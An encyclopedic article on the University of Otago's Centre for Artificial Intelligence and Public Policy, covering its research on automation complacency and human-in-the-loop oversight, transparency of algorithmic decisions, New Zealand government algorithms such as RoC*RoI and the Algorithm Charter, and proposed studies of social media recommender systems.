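# The University of Otago Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy

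## The centre, its people and its research on human oversight and transparency

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP) is a research centre at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. Its members come from law, philosophy, computer science and social work, and they study how governments should use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The university established the centre in 2018, when several New Zealand agencies were facing criticism for using software that scored or sorted members of the public.

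The centre's members have contributed to policy work mainly on three proposals: an independent regulator of government algorithms, experiments inside social media companies on how their feeds affect users, and a law requiring AI developers to supply detectors for the content their systems generate. Much of this work appeared under the names of other organisations, chiefly the New Zealand Law Foundation and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body with expert working groups. The proposals build on earlier, more philosophical research into whether a person can usefully supervise a machine that is nearly always right, and how much explanation of a machine's decisions people should demand.

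### Origins and people

The centre grew out of Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand (the AI and Law project), a three-year study that the University of Otago announced in January 2017. The Law Foundation, a charitable trust that supports legal research, funded it with a $400,000 grant. Colin Gavaghan of the law faculty led the project. He worked with James Maclaurin, who specialised in ethics and the philosophy of science, and Alistair Knott, an AI researcher who had worked mostly on models of human language. They planned to study responsibility, transparency, the displacement of workers and what they called "machine morality". Their early examples were PredPol, a program that American police forces used to predict where crime would occur, and the driverless car that must choose between its passengers and a pedestrian.

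The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021) gives a later figure for its funding, a commitment of up to $432,217. Lynda Hagen, the foundation's director, called this the "lion's share" of what its information law fund had distributed. The full amount is about 22% of the $2 million the foundation had announced for that fund.

In April 2018 members of the project proposed an agency to oversee the state's predictive tools, and on 2 May Clare Curran, the minister for government digital services, said she would formalise the government's relationship with Otago. CAIPP did not yet exist, and she named the Law Foundation Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies, which Gavaghan directed. According to the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018), the university decided to form CAIPP after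 talks with central government and an agreement in principle. CAIPP was to bring together Gavaghan's centre, the AI and Law project and a research group on AI and society.

Gavaghan and Maclaurin became co-directors, with Knott as a founding member. John Gibb, in *Call to heed concerns over AI technology*, reported the launch for the Otago Daily Times later that month and noted recent controversies over predictive analytics at the Accident Compensation Corporation, Immigration New Zealand and the Ministry for Social Development. At the launch, Gavaghan worried that such tools might be unfair, and that public distrust of a few bad ones would spread to predictive systems in general, which he thought had real value. The centre also signed a memorandum with the Department of Internal Affairs. The University of Otago describes it as a means of consulting and sharing research findings, which falls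 well short of a power to approve or stop anything.

Two researchers on the AI and Law project did much of the writing. John Zerilli, its postdoctoral fellow, is the lead author of both papers discussed below. Joy Liddicoat, an associate research fellow, worked on public-sector algorithms and employment law. David Eyers, a computer scientist on the centre's steering committee, studies how to build software whose activities an outsider can audit, and he later joined Knott in the GPAI work. Emily Keddell, a professor of social work who once practised in child protection, had been writing about risk scores for families since 2015, before the project began. In the University of Otago's *AI rules and realities*, an early profile of the centre, she weighed the promise of more accurate prediction against the danger that an algorithm merely reproduces the biases in its data. She did not want a ban,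 but if agencies used the scores at all, she wanted them to aid a social worker's judgement rather than dictate it, which is hard to ensure in practice.

The group has since dispersed. The University of Otago now lists Maclaurin as sole director and Gavaghan as professor of digital futures at the University of Bristol. According to the OECD, Knott is professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington. He was still publishing on the OECD's AI site in January 2025. Gavaghan and Knott remain on the centre's steering committee. As of November 2026, the newest dated items on the centre's news page were Maclaurin's appointment to the Health Research Council in 2024 and a government panel on AI in health, on which he and Knott served in 2023 and 2024. The centre has announced no work of its own there for 2025 or 2026, though an untended web page is weak evidence about a research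 group's activity.

### The control problem

Most of the theory behind the centre's advice is in two papers on the University of Otago's list of the centre's publications. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019), published in the journal Minds and Machines, examines the safeguard officials turn to first, the "human in the loop" rule that a person must review or approve what an automated system recommends. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) warned in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* that such guarantees could become "regulatory placebos", and the Minds and Machines paper explains why.

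It starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation in industrial plants and aircraft usually turns the operator into a supervisor instead of removing them. Supervising is a different job, and in some ways a harder one. Part of the difficulty is that an organisation installs a machine because it is faster than a person or can weigh more factors, and then asks a person to judge whether the machine got it right. In high-frequency trading the supervisor cannot keep up, since many more trades go through while someone diagnoses a fault.

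Attention is another difficulty. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. In RNZ's *The era of artificial intelligence in New Zealand* (2018), Maclaurin said that someone driving a car reacts in about 0.6 of a second, while someone monitoring a self-driving car takes about three seconds. Skills also fade without use, so the expert who is supposed to step in when the machine fails may have lost much of their expertise.

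The four authors concentrate on a further difficulty, the supervisor's attitude. In ILANZ's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a set of slides for a conference of in-house lawyers, Zerilli distinguished two forms of it. Automation complacency occurs when operators assume that the system is infallible and stop actively checking it, so they detect fewer failures. Automation bias is trust so strong that operators ignore other sources of information, including their own senses. For example, a complacent pilot does not check the altimeter, while a biased pilot sees that it disagrees with the autopilot but believes the autopilot anyway.

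Complacency is a trap because a system's good performance causes it. Each correct output gives the operator a reason to put less effort into checking the next one. Complacency is worse when the operator also has manual tasks to attend to. It lessens or disappears when experimenters substitute a less reliable system, because people monitor a machine they distrust.

An invented example shows how making a tool more accurate can lead to more wrong outcomes. Suppose a tool errs in 10% of cases and a wary supervisor catches four in five of those errors, so 2% of all cases end wrongly. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 4% but the supervisor relaxes and catches only one error in five, 3.2% of cases end wrongly. If the error rate falls to 1%, fewer cases end wrongly than at the start, even if the supervisor catches nothing. The danger is therefore greatest with moderately accurate tools, which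 supervisors trust more than they should.

Training does little to reduce this complacency, because operators mostly know already that machines fail but have not seen their own machine fail. Each uneventful day also weakens the effect of the training. Experts become complacent about as readily as novices, extended practice does not eliminate the problem, and explicit briefings about automation bias have not reduced that bias. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, since people who share a monitoring task tend to rely on each other and make less effort.

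Two measures look better. In a 2000 study, participants held accountable for their accuracy showed less automation bias, though later reviewers did not think the result conclusive. Managers can also plant deliberate errors, known as catch trials, to keep supervisors alert. The four authors like this idea but point out that it works by secretly making a reliable system less reliable.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from aviation, shipping, driving and process control. The paper contains no new experiment on officials using machine learning, only the argument that there is no reason to expect them to differ. The analogy is loose for attention, because reading a case file is unlike monitoring an instrument, but it is closer for attitude, and there are some suggestive cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers felt tempted to move their own risk estimates towards the model's.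 In Washington, D.C., a risk assessment system ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, and one explanation is that people had long assumed it had been rigorously validated.

Since the tendency will not go away, the authors propose to design around it with something close to the reverse of a human in the loop. An agency should break a decision into parts and give each part wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Border control already works somewhat like this, with an automatic gate checking passports while officers and sniffer dogs do what the gate cannot. The person then has absorbing work to do and no longer pretends to supervise. The authors also say that staff should often have no power to interfere with the machine's part, and perhaps should not see its outputs. Where person and machine are about equally good at a task, they can hand it back and forth,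 which also helps the person stay skilled.

Everything then depends on the machine being good enough to leave unsupervised, but the paper wrongly treats "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same threshold. One of its examples is a program that predicted the rulings of the United States Supreme Court with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a panel of legal experts. The program beat the experts but was still wrong one time in four. For many purposes, beating the human is a sensible test, because a supervisor who would have done worse alone has little to add. But an agency that stopped looking for errors because it was told a system was "better than human" would be making the mistake the paper describes.

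The authors allow a supporting role, with great caution, for tools that fall short of the threshold, such as those predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. The judge might form a view before consulting the score. They concede that this is close to telling the judge not to use the tool, and they expect complacency to return as the tools improve.

### A system that can only say yes

The paper's worked example is the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state body that has run New Zealand's no-fault injury insurance since 1974. ACC handles around two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to handle at least part of every claim by hand. In 2018 ACC planned to let software approve simple claims, using models it had built from 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016.

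The software first checks each claim for missing information, such as the date of the accident or the claimant's residency status. It then searches the description for words that match a known type of accident, such as "fall" or "rugby accident". Claims that fail either check go to staff. For the rest, a statistical model estimates the probability that ACC should accept the claim, and the software accepts it if the score is above a threshold set by ACC. Otherwise, another model scores the claim for complexity. Claims of low complexity are still accepted, and those of high complexity go to staff. A claim for a cut that needs stitches should be accepted automatically, while one for multiple severe injuries with post-traumatic stress after a car crash should go to staff.

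The software can approve claims but cannot decline them. The paper rightly praises this design, which turns a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one for claimants, because the worst the software can do is send them through the manual process that everyone went through before. Staff do separate work and don't have to sign off the software's approvals, so they don't grow complacent doing it.

The design also favours claimants. A claim that is simple but looks doubtful given past claims will still be accepted, so errors cost the scheme money rather than harming injured people. That is a reasonable choice for an insurer that accepts 96% of claims. A rule that accepted every claim would match ACC's overall record about 96% of the time, so this is an easy case for automation. It is harder to see how to copy the arrangement for parole or child protection, where either decision can do serious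 harm. Some risk of bias also remains. Staff who receive only the claims that the software would not approve may come to treat the referral itself as a reason to doubt the claimant. The paper does not consider this risk, and ACC would need to check for it.

### Is there a double standard?

If people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors, they might at least ask for its decisions to be explainable. The same four researchers examined that demand in a companion paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019), which appeared online in 2018. They favour some legal right to explanation, but object that many proposals require algorithms to provide a kind of explanation that no human decision-maker has ever given.

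The target is deep learning, in which a network of many simple units develops its own method of deciding by adjusting the strengths of its connections during training. Even the developer cannot state that method as a set of rules. Regulators and professional bodies had responded by asking to inspect the inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords went further. It thought that some uses of deep networks might have to wait until thorough explanations were possible, and that regulators should be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

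Zerilli and colleagues respond with evidence about human decision-makers. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence does not reveal the mental process that produced it, and may not know what that process was. People invent justifications afterwards and believe them. Judges seem about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and large parts of judicial discretion can be appealed only on narrow grounds. The legal system accepts all this because reasons are useful in practice. The losing party can see which considerations counted and contest them.

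Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour to say what level of explanation is enough. One can describe a thing's physics, describe its design, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and aims, which Dennett called the intentional stance. For example, we explain why Mary stayed home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would be longer and of no use to anyone who asked. Zerilli and colleagues hold that algorithms need only meet this everyday standard and often can. An insurer's software can show a driver that night trips raised the predicted risk, or that driving at night 10% of the time or less would have earned the cheapest rate. Requiring an explanation of the inner workings as well could keep the more accurate tool out of the places that need it most.

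They consider several grounds for treating machines more strictly than people. One algorithm may make decisions about millions of people, but so may a supreme court, and they think the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. Committee members must justify their views to one another, but they reply that people accept bad justifications. In one experiment, people at a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in who said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why that person should go first. Nobody can punish an algorithm, but they reply that punishment exists to correct bad motives, which an algorithm doesn't have. This last reply is the weakest, because the company that sells the algorithm has motives, and so does the agency that wants to save money with it.

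In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill grants that machines can be as transparent as people, but denies that this settles the matter, because what counts for him is what remains hidden. Hill argues that human opacity is old, similar from person to person and fairly safe, so we know roughly what sort of bad decisions to expect. Machine opacity varies with the data, the goals and the programmer, and it changes fast. A prejudiced official will be prejudiced in familiar ways, but a system may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ones. Hill also raises the fear that an AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, though his argument does not depend on it. His objection is good, but it may be more about testing than explanation, since an auditor can look for unfamiliar errors in the outcomes. Zerilli and colleagues already want regular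 performance audits for high-stakes systems.

Other philosophers object that the everyday standard leaves out design in cases where it matters. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, after its stability software acted on a false signal from one faulty sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down is true in a sense, but it doesn't help an investigator, who needs to know why the engineers let so much depend on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change a system's design, which nobody can do with a judge's brain, so they have a responsibility to examine it. These critics add that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that correspond to no human concept, so an explanation in terms of reasons may not match what the network computes.

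This objection seriously weakens the claim that one standard fits every purpose, but it does less to weaken the claim about what a refused applicant needs to hear. The applicant wants a reason for the refusal and a way to contest it, while a regulator or crash investigator wants the engineering details. A law could require both and keep them distinct.

Psychologists have since reached a view similar to that of the Otago researchers. The British Psychological Society reports on a team who conclude that people wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers, and that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter transparency standards may be impractical and even harmful. The society's digest emphasises the words "more accurate", and the conclusion applies to hiring, healthcare and punishment only once someone has shown that algorithms are more accurate there. The same condition applies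 to the argument made by Zerilli and colleagues. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified once machines are much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, and ask why anyone would install them otherwise.

### The jobs report and the *Citizen's Guide*

The later part of the AI and Law project dealt with employment. In a May 2021 report, Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin declined to predict whether AI would mostly help workers or displace them, and looked for a policy that would do some good either way. They settled on a shorter working week, with a state subsidy to protect pay in work such as nursing and manufacturing. They thought a universal basic income was probably unaffordable.

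MIT Press had published the project's book for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, that February. Zerilli, Maclaurin, Gavaghan, Knott and Liddicoat wrote it with John Danaher and Merel Noorman, two scholars from outside the Otago team. In March Zerilli followed it with an article on how confusion about AI threatens democracy for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

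## Government algorithms: the 2019 report, the Algorithm Charter and later policy

The Otago researchers called for a watchdog in April 2018, during a row over a tool that Immigration New Zealand had been piloting to help staff decide which overstayers to deport first. The tool used past cases to predict the harm and cost of letting a person remain. The Otago Daily Times' *Call for transparency in immigration rulings* listed age, gender, criminal history and illegal employment among the tool's inputs. Critics thought it also used country of origin, which the agency denied. The Green Party called the system illegal, and the pilot went on hold.

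Earlier disputes had concerned an ACC model that predicted how long clients would stay on its books and a tool for predicting child abuse. Researchers at Auckland University of Technology had designed the child abuse tool for New Zealand, but Anne Tolley, a former minister of social development, refused to allow a trial, saying that children should not be treated as "lab rats". The tool was eventually used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *Where did it algo wrong?*, published by Pundit, the Otago group pointed out that the public often did not know such systems existed. The University of Otago suggested that an oversight agency could publish a complete list of them.

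### A list, not an audit

The government produced its own list that October. For Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), 14 agencies answered standard questions about their "operational" algorithms, meaning those that lead to or materially inform decisions with a significant effect on people. RNZ's *Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed* (2019) put the total at 32. These algorithms included one that rates visa applications for risk, one that identifies school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment, and two that police officers use to assess danger at family violence incidents.

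The officials concluded that every algorithm served a policy with a clear public benefit, and that people still made almost all significant decisions. But they found that only a minority of agencies had a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and that few regularly reviewed the algorithms they already used. No agency mentioned asking the people affected for their views.

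Maclaurin welcomed the exercise but said that a list is very different from an audit. In Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*, he noted that it included almost nothing about how accurate the algorithms were, what kinds of mistakes they made or whether the pattern of mistakes differed between groups. Knott wanted a public body to ask of every system how accurate it is, whether there is evidence of bias against particular groups, whether it can explain its decisions, and whether the staff who use it are trained. The list may also have been incomplete. Stats NZ recorded one operational algorithm at the Department of Corrections, but Gavaghan and colleagues pointed to another, an automated scale for predicting sexual reoffending.

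### What to regulate

The group's own study, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, came out in May 2019. Gavaghan and colleagues did not propose a regulator of "AI", because nobody has a definition precise enough for an agency to know whether the rules apply to it. New Zealand's AI Forum, for example, had defined AI as advanced digital technology that does things that would require intelligence if a person did them, which arguably includes pocket calculators, though hardly anyone wants to regulate those.

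The 2019 report focuses on predictive models. A predictive model estimates something unknown from known facts, using a method derived from training data, a set of past cases in which the answer is on record. The unknown may be a future event or an existing fact, such as whether a tax return already filed is fraudulent. The definition covers both an insurer's eighteenth-century table of death rates and a deep neural network. The report treats this breadth as a strength, because people can check how often either one is wrong, in which direction and for whom. The definition excludes software that plans bus routes, because it makes no judgement about individuals, and formulas that rank patients for surgery, because they make no prediction that anyone can later check.

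One of their examples shows why this boundary is awkward. Since 2007 the police had used the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool, a checkbox form whose answers add up to a score. Its designers did not use automated training on data to create it, so it is not a predictive model. An outside reviewer found it reliable for managing young offenders' cases. But before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using it to help decide which young people to send to boot camps. Answers about a teenager's family and friends would then have counted towards punishment. Māori children are more likely to come from families known to child protection services, so the camps would probably have held a disproportionate number of them.

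A regulator concerned only with predictive models would have missed this. The authors therefore also wanted scrutiny of new uses and potential harms, although this brings back some of the vagueness their definition was meant to avoid.

### RoC*RoI

The 2019 report's main New Zealand example of a predictive model is RoC*RoI, short for "risk of reconviction times risk of re-imprisonment". Government psychologists developed it in the mid-1990s to estimate the probability that an offender will return to prison for a new offence within five years. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight and turns the total into a probability. The 30 or so inputs include age, sex, age at first offence, the number and seriousness of past convictions, and time spent in prison. Apart from not reoffending, an offender can do little to change any of them.

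The score has appeared in pre-sentence reports for judges and in reports to the Parole Board. It also influences a prisoner's security classification, access to rehabilitation programmes and level of supervision on a community sentence. Staff consider it alongside professional opinions, which matters because the formula uses only the criminal record. In one case the Court of Appeal gave the example of an offender who becomes tetraplegic after release, whose real risk would then be far below any calculated one. The large effect that an old and fairly simple formula can have on someone's life is a good reason not to limit oversight to the latest technology.

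Ethnicity was originally an input. In 2003, after concerns about its "negative connotations", the Department of Corrections recalibrated the other inputs and reduced the effect of ethnicity to zero. The formula remained just as accurate, because ethnicity was closely correlated with the other variables. For the same reason, removing it may have changed few scores. Gavaghan and colleagues quote Keddell's argument that every other variable, such as age at first offence or number of convictions, will over-identify Māori as high risk. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how people came to be convicted. If the police have watched Māori more closely than others, a longer record partly reflects that closer policing.

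### Accuracy and fairness

The 2019 report called for independent and public oversight of the accuracy of government algorithms, because no systematic oversight of this kind existed. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, since a fraud detector can accuse an honest person or miss a cheat, and tuning it to make fewer errors of one kind generally produces more of the other. The report also rejected an assumption it attributed to the stocktake, that tools offering people help need less scrutiny than tools that punish. If a tool meant to help is inaccurate enough, many people who need the help won't get it.

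Errors can also affect some groups more than others, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, against 22% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Among those who scored seven, 61% of black and 60% of white defendants reoffended, which is compatible with ProPublica's figures.

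In a hypothetical example, a tool flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, it flags 75% of the people who reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| All people flagged | 400 | 200 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 100 | 50 |
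| All people who do not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 16.7% | 6.25% |

People who will not reoffend are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of its flags that are right, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Whenever *t* and *v* are the same for two groups, the group with more reoffending must have the higher rate of wrong flags.

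Suppose the developer improves the tool for Group A until it wrongly flags 6.25% of the people who don't reoffend, the same rate as in Group B, while still catching 300 reoffenders. It then wrongly flags about 38 people in Group A, so about 89% of its flags there are right, against 75% in Group B. A flag no longer indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The conflict would disappear only if both groups reoffended at the same rate or the tool never flagged anyone wrongly.

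A third idea of fairness is to leave out characteristics such as sex. But women are typically less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime in future, so a score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. Gavaghan and colleagues advised agencies to consider which kind of fairness suits each use, rather than recommending one for all. Members of the group added in The Conversation that public evaluations should arguably include results for separate sub-populations. That seems right, because the choice between kinds of fairness determines who is harmed by the tool's mistakes, and an agency should not make that choice in private.

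### Reasons and privacy

Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 already gave New Zealanders a right to written reasons for official decisions about them. The reasons must be intelligible. In a related case under the Privacy Act, a doctor who had applied for specialist training asked the College of Surgeons what information it held about him. The college sent him a sheet of coded scores that didn't show the maximum possible scores. In 2018 a tribunal ordered it to supply the key.

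An agency using a complex model would need to do something similar. The authors suggested adding an explanation system, a second, simpler model that imitates the first closely enough to show which factors mattered. That would meet the everyday standard of explanation from their paper on transparency. They also wanted the algorithms to be open to public inspection, so agencies would have to build them in-house or buy them on terms that allow inspection. New Zealand had mostly done this. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the defendant Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the factors in his case, because the company treated that as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge.

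When Parliament gives an official a discretion, the official generally cannot hand it to someone else without authority. An official who serves as the human in the loop may therefore be acting unlawfully if they have grown complacent and approve whatever the software recommends.

Privacy law was less suited to government algorithms. People supply information for one purpose, but machine learning depends on finding other uses for it. The Privacy Act 1993 allowed agencies to reuse information in anonymous form or for research, but people in anonymised data may become identifiable as techniques improve. The status of inferences, such as a prediction that someone has committed fraud, was unclear. A person who proved a breach usually also had to show that it had harmed them. The report recommended that agencies state more specifically why they are collecting information, and that Parliament consider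 a right to "reasonable inferences".

### Why a new regulator?

The law already prohibited discrimination and required reasons for decisions, but people affected by government algorithms may struggle to enforce these rights. In the University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), Gavaghan said that they often have little economic or political power, and may have no way of knowing that an algorithm affects one part of the population differently from another. The second point is stronger, because legal aid would not let a prisoner who sees only his own score discover a pattern across thousands of scores.

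Existing regulators could look for such patterns. A House of Lords committee had preferred this approach for Britain, and New Zealand already had a Privacy Commissioner and a Human Rights Commission. Gavaghan and colleagues objected that an agency would have to deal with several bodies, that the work would be a substantial extra burden, and that none of the bodies clearly had the expertise to test a model for accuracy or bias. More money could fix much of this, and they accepted that the government might give the job to an existing body with extra resources.

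The 2019 report was more favourable to self-assessment. The Ministry of Social Development's Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework is a detailed questionnaire that asks project teams who will benefit from a tool, who might be harmed and whether it could discriminate. It catches problems while they are still easy to fix, but some harms appear only once a tool is in use. For example, if a program sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, which leads the program to send them back. The public also sees little of an internal questionnaire, and nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed its results.

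Some scholars thought it was too early to create any regulator. The lawyer Chris Reed argued that a regulator needs principles based on the risks it is meant to reduce, and that the risks of AI were not yet known. The 2019 report answered that this might be true of AI in general, but that government use of predictive models posed a range of known risks, and action did not have to wait for a complete list. This is a good answer, and it depends on the report's narrow focus on government predictive models, one of which, RoC*RoI, had been in use for about two decades.

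### The eight steps

The authors outlined how agencies and the regulator might work together:

1. An agency that wants to build or buy an algorithm, or use an old one for a new purpose, puts the proposal through an internal assessment like the ministry's.
2. The assessors write a report on accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency.
3. If the agency's own review finds the proposal unsatisfactory, the team revises and resubmits it.
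4. Once satisfied, the agency sends the regulator a report that includes an accuracy rating.
5. If the regulator sees no new risks, or thinks the agency is managing them adequately, the project goes ahead.
6. Otherwise the regulator can demand more information, impose conditions or, in what the authors presumed would be rare cases, refuse permission altogether.
7. The regulator keeps a register of predictive algorithms in government, and agencies reassess theirs and report back every year or every three years.
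8. The regulator publishes an annual report that gives the uses, inputs and outputs of each algorithm, except where this would help people to game it.

The power to refuse makes this much more than an advice service. The weak point is the accuracy rating, which comes from the agency that wants the tool. Elsewhere the authors mention that technical experts could validate accuracy before a tool goes into use, but they do not include this in the steps. The procedure starts with a new tool or a new use, so RoC*RoI would not undergo the initial check unless the government extended the scheme to existing algorithms. The authors thought extending it would not be especially onerous because there were so few.

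They preferred a relatively "hard-edged" agency that could demand answers and deny permission, but offered no detailed design. They suggested that its members should include experts in computer science, law and ethics, and someone who could speak about Māori experience. They did not decide whether it should be a new body, or what would happen to a department that ignored it. The few foreign regulators they could learn from were very new.

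Outside experts mostly welcomed the study. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Amy Fletcher praised its survey of the law, while Benjamin Liu, a commercial lawyer, stressed the benefits of AI and wanted new rules only when needed. The computer scientist David Parry thought that the study understated the risks and that inspecting these systems and checking that they comply with rules was not enough to assess them. He wanted something like a medicines agency, which would require independent studies showing that an algorithm works, monitor the outcomes and be able to stop its use. The authors had also considered the medicines model, and Parry's version would fix the main weakness in their procedure but cost more.

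### The charter and the strategy

In July 2020 the government instead launched a much softer measure, the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, which more than 20 agencies signed. Signatories promise to explain in plain English how algorithms inform their decisions, include a Māori perspective, consult the people affected and manage bias in their data. They also promise regular peer review for unintended consequences, a contact point for the public and a way to challenge decisions.

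A risk matrix determines how firmly these promises apply. An agency rates how likely an unintended harmful outcome is and how serious or widespread its effects would be. The agency must apply the charter if the combined risk is high, should apply it if the risk is moderate, and could apply it if the risk is low.

The charter addresses many of the same issues as the 2019 study but provides almost none of the powers the study proposed. It is voluntary, and there is no regulator to check an agency's risk rating, refuse an algorithm or penalise an agency for breaking a commitment. An agency that underestimates a tool's risk can exempt itself from the commitments. The overlap is not good evidence that the Otago group influenced the charter, because the commitments largely follow six principles that the Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward issued in May 2018, a year before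 the study appeared. The Otago researchers had already told Scoop that those principles were mostly sensible but not enforceable, and the same is true of the charter. Its approach to human oversight does fit their research fairly well, since agencies promise to explain what part people play in a decision but need not have a person approve each one.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the charter's first year in 2021 and found that agencies widely supported it but had difficulty putting it into practice. Later policy remained voluntary. The Public Service AI Framework, issued in early 2025, gave agencies principles based on the OECD's. The national AI strategy followed in July 2025 and mainly aimed to encourage businesses to adopt AI.

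Ministers argued for a "light-touch" approach. They reasoned that privacy, consumer and human rights law already applies whatever technology an organisation uses, that Parliament can amend it where gaps appear, and that a separate AI law might discourage investment. The argument has some merit, since in 2025 the Privacy Commissioner used existing powers to issue a binding code on biometric systems such as facial recognition.

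Gavaghan and colleagues also wanted to make full use of existing law before adding to it. They disagree with this approach about who should check that agencies obey the law. The charter, the framework and the strategy all left this checking mainly to the agencies themselves, to regulators with other work to do, and to individuals who may not know that an algorithm was involved.

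## Experiments on social media recommender systems

The Official Information Act gives New Zealanders a right to reasons for their decisions from government agencies, but not from Facebook or YouTube. Those platforms use recommender systems, software that learns from each user's behaviour, to choose and order the items in the user's feed. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a report GPAI published that November, proposed that governments and companies jointly test whether these systems lead people towards harmful content. Three of its eleven authors (Knott, Eyers and Andrew Trotman) were Otago computer scientists. Gavaghan was also a project member, and Maclaurin and Zerilli commented on drafts.

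### A system that learns from its own effects

A platform holds too many items to rank them all for every user, so its recommender system usually works in two steps. It first makes a shortlist by comparing the user's past behaviour with that of similar users. A neural network then scores each item on the shortlist, largely by predicting how much the user will engage with it, for example by clicking, sharing, commenting or lingering. Companies keep the details secret and also use other measures, such as satisfaction, but Knott and colleagues thought engagement was probably the main one.

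Tastes change, so companies regularly retrain their systems on recent behaviour. But users mostly choose from what the feed offers, so their behaviour partly reflects earlier recommendations. In an invented example, a user's feed is half politics and half cooking, and she clicks on 11% of the political items and 10% of the cooking items. If each retraining sets the new mix in proportion to her clicks, the ratio of politics to cooking grows by a tenth every time. After 24 retrainings, politics fills about 91% of her feed, although her tastes have not changed. Designers guard against this by having the system also show items about which it has no strong prediction, a technique called exploration, but the rest of the feed still depends on what the system learned earlier.

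A narrow feed is often harmless, and people with a particular illness or a passion for one football team may welcome it. The concern about harm depends on the further claim that users are slightly drawn to harmful material to begin with. Knott and colleagues cited studies in which people tended to share political messages that expressed moral outrage, mentioned an opposing group or contained falsehoods. Even a slight tendency could matter if the recommender system compounded it. They also drew on a mathematical model by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which the feedback loop between user and system can have this effect. The model shows only that the effect is possible, and Knott and colleagues treated whether it happens to real users as an empirical question.

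### Why outside studies did not settle it

Researchers outside the companies had tried to answer that question in several ways, with conflicting results. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) described the main attempts. It was a follow-up that Knott co-led after his move to Wellington.

One study found that between 1996 and 2016 political polarisation in the United States rose most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people did. That suggests social media was not the main cause, but older people are also more likely to trust what they see online. Another study looked at recommendations from 800 political YouTube channels and found that they led away from extreme channels. It relied on data that YouTube supplies for an anonymous viewer with no history, so it could not measure the effect of personalisation,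 which is the concern. When researchers sent automated users through YouTube, these did reach more extreme channels, but programs that click by simple rules imitate people poorly. Studies that logged volunteers' browsing found slightly more political segregation among American social media users and a more varied news diet among German ones. However, the people most open to extremism may be the least likely to volunteer for such studies.

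None of these studies changed the recommender system itself, so none could separate its effect from everything else in users' lives. An experiment in East Jerusalem came closer. The researchers recruited young adults who were new to Twitter and randomly assigned them either to identify themselves and their contacts when they joined or to join without doing so, which gave the system much less information about them. After four months, the two groups did not differ overall in how radicalised they were, though they did differ in ways that depended on how inward-looking a person's social network was. The sample was small, and the researchers could not ensure that everyone followed instructions.

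Social media companies routinely run A/B tests, giving different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what the groups do. In large random groups, differences in age, politics and friends even out, so the company can attribute a difference in behaviour to the version. Many companies also test versions offline, on a statistical model of how users respond, built from the logs of earlier experiments. Companies mostly use these methods to keep people on the platform, but Knott and colleagues wanted to use them to answer a question of public interest.

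### The proposed New Zealand study

The researchers chose terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) because companies and governments were already working together on it. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate TVEC online. The companies also promised to review how their algorithms might drive users towards TVEC.

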